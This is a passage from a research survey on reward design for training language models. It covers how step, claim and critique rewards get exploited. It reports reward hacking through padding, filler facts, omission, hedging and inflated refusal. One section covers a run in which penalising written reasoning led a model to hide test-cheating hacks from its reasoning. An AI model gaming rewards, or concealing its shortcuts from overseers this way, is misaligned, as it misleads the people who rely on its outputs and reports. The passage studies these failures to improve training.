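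In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a Qwen process reward model that scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. When they paired solutions with unrelated questions, the scores hardly changed. This may help explain why a reward model can rate "Thank you." as a good first step in mathematics, although PURE used a different reward model.

In the first of two attacks on reward models, Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The tokens raised the average score from a small Skywork model, which uses the last step's score, from 0.24 to 0.95. With the Qwen model, which uses the lowest step score, the average fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The researchers suggest that using the minimum protected the Qwen model, though a larger Skywork model also resisted fairly well without it.

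Language models trained on process rewards alone exploited both types of reward model, with rewards rising above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Training with the Skywork reward model led to elaborate but faulty reasoning, and training with the Qwen reward model led to text that avoided mistakes by saying very little. Using the minimum step score may have blocked the attack that added text, but it couldn't stop a model from leaving text out.

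Changing the scorer can also reduce exploitation, even when the unit stays the same. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained one reward model on human step labels and another on the same solutions without labels, using a language model's own probabilities to locate errors. Policies quickly learned to exploit the first. They still exploited the second, but less often and less severely. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains a reward model to focus on the weakest step, still lists reward hacking during reinforcement learning as an open problem.

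### The unit or the aggregation rule

The aggregation rule, together with the normalisation, explains most of the filler in these experiments. PURE gives the clearest evidence because its main comparison changes the rule while keeping the steps and the reward model the same. Under the sum, the model was planning without solving by training step 25, while under the minimum it didn't fail until step 270, when it wrote almost nothing instead of too much. In ScalePRM, with the same judge and steps, one formula doubled the length of solutions and another reduced them to a single step.

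These exploits depend on the unit of feedback. If the whole response gets a single score, the model has no step count to adjust, and putting everything in one step helps only if the model controls where steps begin and end. Cutting the text at fixed lengths would stop a model from merging steps by leaving out blank lines or tags. It would not stop padding when segment scores are summed or averaged, because a longer response would still have more segments.

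Another option is to fix the number of scores. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) trains models to explain charts by comparing their reasoning with a reference solution. It averages the similarity of a set number of opening steps and scores everything after them as one block, so extra steps can't add scores or change the divisor. This removes the direct reward for extra steps, and a separate reward requires the total length to stay within a range. Filler could still fit inside the final block, but the study doesn't test whether models exploit that. The method also needs a reference solution for every training problem.

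## Rewards for factual claims: hedging, omission and filler

A model can vary the number of claims in factual prose, just as it can vary the number of steps in a solution. It can leave out a claim that might be false, soften it with "possibly", or add safe facts that nobody asked for. Whether doing so increases the reward depends on how the reward function combines judgments of individual claims into a score.

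### From claims to a score

Once an extractor has listed an answer's claims, a search engine or a set of documents supplies evidence about each one, and a language model classifies the claim as supported or unsupported. If S of an answer's T claims are supported, the answer's precision is S/T. Some methods also reward quantity through a recall score, min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims needed for a recall of 1. F1@K combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

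Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new response, and claim checking used to be too slow for that. VeriScore took about two minutes to extract and check the claims in a response. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cut that to under five seconds, mostly by processing the claims in parallel.

The verdicts measure support rather than truth, so a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from biographies against the person's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. They also had two annotators audit 300 claims. Among the claims on which the annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Training on such verdicts therefore discourages some true claims,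 probably the poorly documented ones, and unstable claim extraction adds further noise.

### What S/(1+T) rewards

The main term in Chen and colleagues' reward is S/(1+T). The added 1 avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. Here is the term for several versions of an answer that starts with ten claims, eight of them supported:

| Version | S | T | S/(1+T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 10 | 0.73 |
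| Five true but irrelevant claims added | 13 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Two unsupported claims dropped | 8 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Two unsupported claims corrected | 10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Two dropped and five irrelevant ones added | 13 | 13 | 0.93 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the two unsupported claims gets almost as high a score as correcting them, even if the reader needed that information. Adding irrelevant facts raises the score by making the errors a smaller share of the claims. The version that omits the difficult claims and adds filler scores higher than the one that gets everything right. An honest "I don't know" scores no better than an answer in which every claim is false.

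The formula also implies a minimum confidence for each extra claim. If the evidence has probability p of supporting it, adding the claim changes the expected score from S/(1+T) to (S + p)/(2 + T), which is higher only if p is greater than the current score. In the original answer, a new claim needs a better than 73% chance of support. Once the two unsupported claims are removed, it needs better than 89%, so adding an important date with an 85% chance of support would lower the expected score. Irrelevant facts easily meet this threshold because the model can pick ones that are almost certain to be supported.

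Chen and colleagues ran into both problems. When they rewarded only factuality, answers became shorter and less detailed. In another early experiment, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their full reward adds a term for detail and one for relevance:

reward = S/(1+T) + λ × log(1+S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0)

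With this reward, they report 23.1 percentage points less hallucination on average over six benchmarks, and 23% more supported facts per answer.

The detail term also counts irrelevant facts, so only the relevance term can discourage filler. According to Amatya and colleagues, the released code sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1. The five irrelevant claims in the table add 0.085 to the reward, so including them raises the expected reward unless doing so has more than an 85% chance of turning a win with the judge into a loss.

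### The same feedback at three sizes

In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters where in a response such verdicts are applied. Their model checks its own answers by splitting each one into sentences, extracting the statements in each sentence, comparing them with Wikipedia passages and rating how informative they are. Each statement's truthfulness reward goes to the token where the statement ends, and important statements count for more. A separate reward for informative sentences is meant to stop the model from refusing or answering very briefly.

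Wen and colleagues trained two models with PPO on HotpotQA questions and tested them on three sets of prompts. The sentence version of the experiment gives feedback at the end of each sentence, while the response version combines all of that feedback into one value. Accuracy in the table is the average share of correct statements across the three prompt sets.

| Model | Unit of reward | Accuracy | Correct facts, HotpotQA | Correct facts, SQuADv2 | Correct facts, biographies | Biography prompts answered |
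|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No training | 0.638 | 9.1 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 73% |
| | Response | 0.651 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 65% |
| | Sentence | 0.655 | 7.9 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 64% |
| | Statement | 0.668 | 7.3 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No training | 0.639 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 17.6 | 84% |
| | Response | 0.647 | 3.6 | 17.7 | 15.9 | 88% |
| | Sentence | 0.669 | 5.3 | 21.6 | 17.1 | 92% |
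| | Statement | 0.686 | 6.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 | 79% |

Accuracy rises as the unit of feedback gets smaller. Every version uses the same kind of feedback, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of unit size. However, each model judges its own output, so the judges also become less alike during training.

The effect on omission depends on the model. With each smaller unit of feedback, Qwen gave fewer correct facts on all three test sets and answered fewer biography prompts, so some of its gain in accuracy may come from saying less. Llama lost the most correct facts under the response reward. It kept more of them under the statement reward, but also declined more biography prompts.

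Changing the judge affected Llama much more than changing the unit of feedback. When Wen and colleagues replaced self-checking with a fixed judge, correct facts per biography fell from 17.3 to 5.7 with DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 6.8 with Qwen2.5-7B, while the largest gap between units was 1.4. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.686 to 0.663 and 0.679 respectively.

### Rewards that can count an omission

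An omission leaves no text to mark, so a reward can count it only if the judge has some idea of what the answer should have contained.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of long image captions, gets this from a second caption. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, then checks each against the image, since the reference can be wrong too. It gives each error a severity. False details usually get 3 and missing ones 2, and these levels carry weights of 1.6 and 1.25. One version of the reward counts only the model's own errors:

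reward = 1 − (weighted errors in the model's caption) / (1.6 × number of differences)

Suppose the judge finds five differences, and the model's caption miscounts some chairs and leaves out the text of a menu. The reward is 1 − (1.6 + 1.25)/8 = 0.64. If the judge still lists five differences, leaving out the chairs as well would raise the reward only to 0.69, while counting them correctly would raise it to 0.84. Dropping the false claim therefore gives less than a quarter of the benefit of correcting it, whereas under S/(1+T) it gives most of the benefit.

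A second version, the relative reward, compares the model's errors with those in the reference. In both versions, the judge assesses individual claims, but each caption still receives a single number as its reward. In the comparison runs, the same judge scored the whole caption from 0 to 10, with or without the reference. All runs used the same starting model, images and training settings.

Whole-caption scores quickly reduced hallucination, but captions became much shorter and left out more, especially when the judge had no reference. The claim-level rewards kept captions longer, and the relative version kept omissions low. The effect is also visible on CapAbility, a captioning benchmark that tests whether captions contain the right details:

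| Reward | Average F1 | F1 for numbers of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Whole caption, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Whole caption, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Claims, own errors only | 69.3 | 45.6 |
| Claims, relative to reference | 71.5 | 49.8 |

The whole-caption judge had instructions to penalise hallucination more than omission, but they didn't specify by how much. The claim-level weights set that ratio, and changing them shifted the balance between the two errors even though the unit stayed the same. With equal weights, the relative reward led to 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts per image. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, it led to 1.32 hallucinations and 0.92 missing facts.

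Judging smaller pieces of text doesn't prevent omission if the judge looks only for errors. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to check every sentence of long answers. Its grounding reward is 1 if an answer has no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise. It also used a checklist of key points for each question, written by the researchers, to measure coverage and as an alternative reward. In the table, grounding is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences.

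| Model | Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| | Grounding | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| | Grounding, number of supported sentences, preference | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| | Grounding, checklist, preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| | Checklist | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No training | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
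| | Grounding | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| | Grounding, number of supported sentences, preference | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| | Grounding, checklist, preference | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| | Checklist | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

The all-or-nothing rule strongly favours short answers. If each factual sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 16 of them passes 44% of the time and one with eight passes 66%. By the same calculation, cutting Qwen's answers from 16.0 to 11.7 factual sentences would have raised grounding from 0.214 to about 0.32 even if no sentence had become more reliable. For the DeepSeek model, the cut from 19.4 to 8.6 would have raised it to about 0.50, which is almost the whole gain. These estimates are rough because the scores average over four quite different benchmarks.

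The table understates the incentive to shorten answers. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank so sharply within a few training steps that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. Training on grounding alone also hurt performance on tasks where grounding hardly matters. Qwen's win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

Rewarding the number of supported sentences made Qwen's responses longer again but didn't restore coverage, because the extra sentences didn't have to contain what the question asked for. Adding the checklist, which penalizes missing content as the reference caption does, improved both grounding and coverage over the untrained model in both model families.

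These results are compatible with those of *ClaimDiff-RL*, although whole-response scores led to omission in that caption study and a score built from sentence verdicts led to it here. In both studies, the rewards that performed best penalize missing content and give the whole response a single number.

### When refusing pays

A reward can also lead a model to decline to answer at all. KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, trains a model on short factual questions. Its correctness reward is +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. Declining gets a higher reward on average whenever p is below two thirds, so the model is discouraged from giving an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

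In four of the five KnowRL training runs in the reproduction, the model ended up refusing at least 96% of the time. Those runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the paper's, or skipped the initial fine-tuning. With the paper's settings and the initial fine-tuning, the refusal rate stayed at 0.2% under the same reward. The reward encourages refusal, but the rest of the training setup affects whether the model learns to refuse.

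Accuracy is often calculated only over the questions a model answers, so it can rise even when the model gives fewer right answers. By this measure, KnowRL reports a rise from 1.92% to 4.56% on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of the questions and found a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But refusals had increased from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of right answers had fallen from nine to two.

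Some of these refusals are appropriate, since a model that would be right 2% of the time should usually say that it doesn't know. The reward is flawed because it treats that case the same as the 60% case.

### Hedging and honest uncertainty

A hedge keeps a doubtful claim in the answer but makes it harder to mark wrong. Suppose the Eiffel Tower answer had said that the tower "may have opened in 1899". A claim extractor might remove "may have", and then the hedge has no effect on S/(1+T). It might keep the phrase, and the checker might then be more lenient. Or it might discard the statement as unverifiable, which removes an error from T. In all three cases, hedging this false claim doesn't lower the score.

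*ClaimDiff-RL* has two defences against hedging. The judge's instructions count a vague or either-or description as an error if the image is clear, but allow it if the image really is ambiguous. A separate program then counts phrases such as "possibly", "appears" and "hard to tell", and reduces the reward:

reward × exp(−0.1 × (hedges − free allowance))

The penalty applies only when the caption contains more than one hedge per 90 words. A 250-word caption can contain two hedges without penalty. With five hedges, it keeps 74% of its reward.

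Training without this penalty, but with the same judge and weights, roughly doubled the rate of hedging, from 0.89 to 1.75 phrases per 100 words. The judge's instruction alone therefore left a good deal of hedging. In a 250-word caption, these rates amount to about two hedges with the penalty and four without, so the penalised model used roughly as many hedges as it could without being penalised. The penalty barely affected accuracy or coverage. The model averaged 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts per image with the penalty, and 1.60 and 0.76 without it. This test covers only one claim-level reward, so it can't show whether claim-level training causes more hedging than whole-caption training.

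The phrase counter can't distinguish honest uncertainty from evasion, because it treats "possibly red" the same way for a car in fog and for a plainly red one. A hedge is honest if it reflects real doubt, which we can test across many answers by checking whether hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones. If a model hedges everything equally, readers can't use its hedges to judge which claims are less reliable. Wen and colleagues take a step toward this test by giving their judge separate labels for correct and false hedged statements.

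In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) replace vague wording with numbers. Their model reasons about the question, then lists its claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of the claims it gives a confidence of 0.3 are true. At test time, a user can drop every claim below a chosen confidence level, which still loses information but lets the user decide how much. The final answer shows the confidence of each remaining claim.

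Training takes place in stages. After teaching the format, Liu and Wang train the confidences with DPO. The two responses in each pair make the same claims, but in the preferred one another model has raised the confidence of true claims and lowered that of false ones. The pairs therefore isolate confidence from content, much as minimal edits isolate an error. The last stage uses GRPO to improve the claims themselves:

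reward = Σ over claims of (1 if the claim is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.6 × number of claims

A correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so making a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being correct is above 60%. Unlike the S/(1+T) threshold, this one doesn't rise as the rest of the answer improves. But irrelevant claims also add 0.4 if they are true, so a response that fails a separate check for relevance, verifiability or faithfulness to its reasoning gets −1 overall.

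This reward applies only to the tokens that state the claims. The training algorithm masks the confidence numbers and the reasoning about them, so rewarding a correct claim doesn't also reinforce whatever confidence the model attached to it.

Liu and Wang also tried training correctness and confidence together, by adding 1 − (correctness − confidence)² to the reward for each claim. In principle this discourages both overconfidence and blanket caution. For claims that are true 90% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.9 has an average squared error of 0.09, while 0.5 has an error of 0.25. But after training, about 95% of the model's stated confidences were above 0.9, because most claims had become correct and high confidence was usually the right guess. GRPO also compares whole responses that make different claims, so differences in correctness outweighed the signal about confidence.

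On the FactBench benchmark, staged training reached an AUROC of 0.667, compared with at most 0.621 for joint training and 0.541 for the untrained model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. After staged training, the model ranked about a third of such pairs in the wrong order. On biographies, staged training scored 0.676, slightly below the 0.691 for confidences computed from the untrained model's token probabilities.

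The share of correct claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. On a benchmark with lists of expected facts, Liu and Wang found that recall stayed close to the untrained model's. Recall fell when they raised the amount subtracted for each claim from 0.6 to 1, which leaves a correct claim with no reward.

### Irrelevant facts and the reproduction study

Amatya and colleagues give the most direct evidence on filler. In their October 2026 study, they could not fully reproduce any of the five methods. They then trained each method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the results on the same tests. Besides KnowRL and FactAlign, the methods were:

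- FactGRPO, which uses the reward from Chen and colleagues.
- FLAME, which applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by claim precision.
- FAITH, which tells the model in the prompt whether it probably knows the answer.

A language model labelled each supported claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question. For every method that still wrote long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim. In FactGRPO training on biographies, the average reward rose with the number of such claims.

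One prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it wasn't sure it had any information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 under S/(1+T), which requires at least 13 claims. Stopping after the admission would have scored 0, because the formula rewards the safe facts but not admitting ignorance or leaving out the biography.

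Yet a reward for filler isn't proof that training produced it. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives the average amount of filler per answer:

| Training | Supported claims, biographies | Irrelevant | Supported claims, general questions | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.9 | 18.2 | 3.7 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 1.3 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
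| KnowRL | 11.3 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 1.1 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The untrained model writes as much filler as most of the trained ones. FactGRPO writes less filler than the untrained model in biographies and slightly more on general questions. The relevance term made little difference. An earlier run without it produced 1.1 irrelevant claims per biography and 4.8 per general answer, compared with 1.0 and 4.4 on the same prompts with the term.

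The human audit suggests that all these counts are too high. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of the labels for relevant claims but only 55% of those for irrelevant ones.

Factuality barely improved, and only two long-answer results were significantly better than the untrained model's, both after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH's precision rose because its answers shrank to about one word. FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342, a gain that was significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23.

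FactAlign, which adds sentence labels to response labels, had mixed results. When Amatya and colleagues tested its released model, built on Llama 3 8B, supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0, with hardly any change in the total. But when they retrained a smaller model without the general-purpose data in the original recipe, F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401. On the common tests, FactAlign didn't improve on the untrained model. Sentence-level labels may have helped the released model, but they apparently don't help without the right data.

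Much of the change in behaviour came from fine-tuning, before any reward was used. In FAITH, fine-tuning on short answers cut the model's biographies from 274 words to three, and they stayed that short during reinforcement learning. FactGRPO's model declined to answer 37% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 11% before training, but the initial fine-tuning had already produced this increase. Across the methods, the later training stage changed precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points.

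The study is a limited test of these rewards. It trained each method once, on one model, updating only a small set of added parameters and often for less time than the original papers. The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and its average reward barely changed, so it can't show how the model would learn to raise that reward. A full run might produce the improvement that Chen and colleagues report or considerably more filler.

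## When feedback covers only part of the output

Most rewards cover only part of what a model produces. A claim checker doesn't score text that makes no claim, and an answer checker doesn't score the reasoning. Training reduces errors in the scored part, but those errors may still appear elsewhere in the output.

Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by writing a function that just returns the values the tests expect, and it mentions this plan in its written reasoning. If a judge penalises only the reasoning, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating without writing about it. Similarly, if a judge checks only the first paragraph of a biography, an error such as a false date may move to the third.

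| What happens to the error | In the scored part | In the whole output |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |
| It stays, but the scored part no longer mentions it | Fewer mentions | As many errors as before |
| It moves to an unscored part | Fewer errors | As many errors as before, in different places |

The scored part improves in every row, so researchers can't distinguish these outcomes from the reward alone. They also need a separate check, kept out of the reward, that covers the whole output (including any code or actions) and records where each error occurs. Because error rates change during training anyway, they need a comparison run without the penalty too.

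### A penalty on written reasoning

Google reported a real example of the second row, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes at length.

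During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures measure different things, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer such terms, either when it mentioned a hack or elsewhere. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought it had improved a lot.

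In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which may have happened anyway.

### Rewards for the answer alone

The reverse case is much more common, since outcome rewards don't score the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured how a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's reasoning changed during training on 40 kinds of puzzle.

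Their first measure, causal importance, tests whether the model uses its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token k, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p(k) of the answer that it gives after the full reasoning of T tokens:

causal importance = average over k of D(p(k), p(T))

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model assigns its answer a probability of 0.9 before writing anything and that probability stays the same throughout, causal importance is zero.

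The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning leads a reader to the answer. Any explicit statement of the answer is removed from the reasoning, and another model then works out the answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question together. Sufficiency is the share of cases where the two results match.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. In a matrix transformation task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan that skipped the intermediate matrices. In a geometry task, the model learned to write out more of its calculations, and both measures rose. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

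Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need its reasoning for many of these tasks, so they trained it again to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average about 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

If a model's reasoning doesn't affect its answer and only the answer is rewarded, a false step in the reasoning never lowers the reward. Training also makes the false step more likely whenever the answer is right.

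*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) lists several other studies in which outcome rewards raised accuracy without making the reasoning a more faithful account of how the model reaches its answer. It also cites a finding that models trained to reason are less likely to follow a deliberately corrupted step. This could be good, if the models detect the error, or bad, if their answers don't depend on their stated reasoning.

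### Can a reward for the reasoning repair this?

Yu and colleagues added either measure to the answer reward, with equal weight. Accuracy stayed about the same, and rewarding one measure generally improved the other too. Because a model could raise sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, they also tried a stricter version of that measure that removes paraphrases of the question, and sufficiency still improved.

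By contrast, in *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, a reward for faithful reasoning produced about the same results as a reward for accuracy alone. Even the property that the reward targeted didn't improve. The paper's explanation is that a model can earn this reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning text, whatever it contains. Results also varied more among three runs with the same accuracy reward than between the two kinds of reward.

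The causal importance reward seems open to the same exploit, because it cuts reasoning off without replacing it with filler of the same length. A model could score well by not settling on an answer until it had written enough words. But that alone wouldn't make its reasoning more informative. Sufficiency also rose, which suggests that the content did improve.

Demonstrations also helped. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model, leaving the final answers out of this training. They then trained it with the ordinary answer reward. With 512 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.75, compared with 0.05 and less than 0.1 without examples. Accuracy reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% with none. Fine-tuning on the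 reasoning without the answers therefore improved the model's answers, though o3-mini's examples also taught it how to solve the puzzles.

### Why unscored text changes

A reward for the answer can change the reasoning in two ways. The first is ordinary credit assignment. Most algorithms, including GRPO, apply the answer's reward to the reasoning before it as well as to the answer itself.

The second is that the same weights, or parameters, produce both parts. Even if the algorithm updates the model only on an answer token, the new parameters will also write the next response's reasoning. For a small update, the effect on a reasoning token is approximately:

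change in log P(reasoning token) ≈ step size × advantage of answer token × [∇ log P(answer token) · ∇ log P(reasoning token)]

The product in brackets is positive if the same parameter changes would make both tokens more likely. It is probably positive when the model writes the same thing in similar contexts. If training penalises "the tower opened in 1899" in the answer, the date should become less likely in the reasoning too.

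This spillover is welcome when the penalty falls on a false date, but less so when it falls on an honest admission. A model that learns not to write "I copied the expected values" in its answer may become less likely to write it in its reasoning, even though nobody scored the reasoning. Yu and colleagues' results don't establish how large this effect is, because credit assignment could explain the same changes.

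### Masking

Masking sets the advantage to zero for every token outside the chosen ones, so the feedback no longer assigns those tokens credit or blame directly. Their probabilities can still change, because training on the chosen tokens updates weights that all tokens share. A masked token may also follow different text from before, since training has changed what the model writes earlier on. If a false claim comes from bad reasoning and the mask covers that reasoning, training discourages the claim but not the reasoning that led to it.

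Liu and Wang used masking to protect their model's stated confidences while training its claims. The table compares the model before and after this training. AUROC measures how well the confidences separate true claims from false ones.

| Test set | Correct claims | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 82.5% → 84.4% | 0.648 → 0.667 |
| LongFact | 89.8% → 90.2% | 0.656 → 0.669 |
| Biographies | 64.7% → 65.9% | 0.688 → 0.676 |

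The confidences remained about as informative as before, so the side effects of this stage were small. But the claims also hardly changed, which left little opportunity for them. The main comparisons don't include the same stage without the mask, so we can't tell how much damage the mask prevented.

The previous stage, DPO on pairs that differed only in confidence, had a far larger side effect. It raised the share of correct claims from 78.1% to 82.5% on FactBench and from 49.2% to 64.7% on biographies, which was more than the later feedback on the claims themselves achieved.

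Shared weights may explain some of this gain, but a simpler explanation is that the pairs changed how the model reasons about its confidence, which it does before listing its claims. A model that has just written that it is unsure of a date may choose a different claim or leave the date out.

### Where errors fall in long answers

An error in one sentence can also lead to errors in later ones. If the Eiffel Tower answer gives 1899 as the opening year, a later sentence may say that the fair took place in 1899 too. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of being false until the first false one, and a 20% chance from then on. The tenth sentence is then false 10.5% of the time, compared with 5% for the first, entirely because of earlier errors.

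In this example, a ten-sentence answer contains 0.80 false sentences on average. Preventing the first error helps more than preventing the errors that follow from it, since halving the 5% chance of a first error reduces the average to 0.43, while halving the 20% chance of a false sentence after that reduces it only to 0.60.

Image descriptions seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that towards the end of a description, models mention more objects that aren't in the picture and fewer that are. This alone doesn't show that early errors cause later ones, because a model might instead describe the obvious objects first and then start guessing, or rely less on the image as its own text gets longer.

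Peng and colleagues therefore removed invented objects from the second sentence, and later sentences then contained fewer invented objects and more real ones. Correcting the third sentence had a similar effect on the text after it. Since the images and the model were the same, early errors do seem to cause some of the later ones, but guessing and inattention to the image may cause the rest.

Their training method, SENTINEL, applies this idea to preference pairs:

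1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description.
2. A program extracts the objects that each candidate mentions, and two object detectors look for them in the image. An object counts as invented only if neither detector finds it. If they disagree, the method ignores that object.
3. A candidate without invented objects becomes the preferred sentence, and one with an invented object becomes the rejected sentence.
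4. The preferred sentence joins the description, and the process repeats.

As in Step-DPO, the earlier text counts as part of the prompt, so each comparison covers only the sentence where an error first appears. The preferred sentence also has to mention something already in the description. Using accurate sentences about unrelated objects as the preferred ones gave worse results.

SENTINEL reduced invented objects by about 92% on the Object HalBench benchmark and by about 65% on AMBER. Before training, 52.7% of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model's descriptions on Object HalBench contained at least one invented object. Two earlier preference methods, HA-DPO and POVID, reduced that share only to 37.0% and 33.4%. They also used different training data from SENTINEL, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of sentence-level feedback.

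SENTINEL's feedback is also partial, because the detectors only check whether an object exists. A sentence that gets the object's colour or position wrong can still be the preferred one, so the model could have learned to make fewer errors about which objects exist but more about their properties. Performance on general visual questions held steady or improved, which is some evidence against a large shift, but those tests don't count the errors in long descriptions. As with Step-DPO, the pairs also give the model no practice in recovering from a mistake.

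### The missing comparison

No study appears to compare where errors occur across units of feedback with everything else held fixed. Wen and colleagues came close by applying the same kind of factual feedback to statements, sentences and whole responses, but they report totals for each answer. Recording the position of each false statement in such an experiment, and whether it followed another, would fill much of the gap.

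The training formulas suggest that with PPO and a single reward at the end, early errors may be slower to disappear than late ones. Sentence rewards should shorten that delay, and they also penalise the first false sentence partly for those that follow. GRPO has no such bias towards correcting late errors sooner. Mask-DPO gives every false sentence in a rejected response the same weight, even if the first one led to all the others.

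## Written critiques and the text they point to

A low score for a sentence doesn't show what is wrong with it. A written comment such as "The tower opened in 1889, not 1899" shows where the error is, what it is and how to correct it. But training algorithms work with numbers assigned to tokens, so developers still need a way to decide which tokens the comment is about.

Developers can train a model on critiques of its own answers, or train a critic, a model that writes critiques of other models' answers. Either way, a comment in a critique can apply to a whole answer, to one reasoning step or to a quoted span, which is a piece of the answer copied word for word. The reward may apply to a different unit than the comment does. For example, some critics comment on single lines of code but receive one reward for the whole critique.

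### From a comment to token rewards

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, turn comments into token rewards in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a one-paragraph critique, and quotes the good and bad spans that the critique supports. For summaries, it can quote at most two of each.
2. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learns to write the same kind of critique and choose the spans.
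3. During reinforcement learning, this reward model critiques each new answer. A program finds the quoted spans and gives +1 to every token in a good span, −1 to every token in a bad one and 0 to the rest.
4. PPO adds the KL penalty and computes an advantage for each token.

If the critique of the Eiffel Tower answer quotes "opened in 1899" as a bad span, "opened in" gets the same penalty per token as the wrong date. A longer quotation also gets a larger total penalty. The bad spans in the summary data range from 1 to 22 tokens, so the penalty for one fault can be anywhere from 1 to 22 points, depending on how much the critique quotes.

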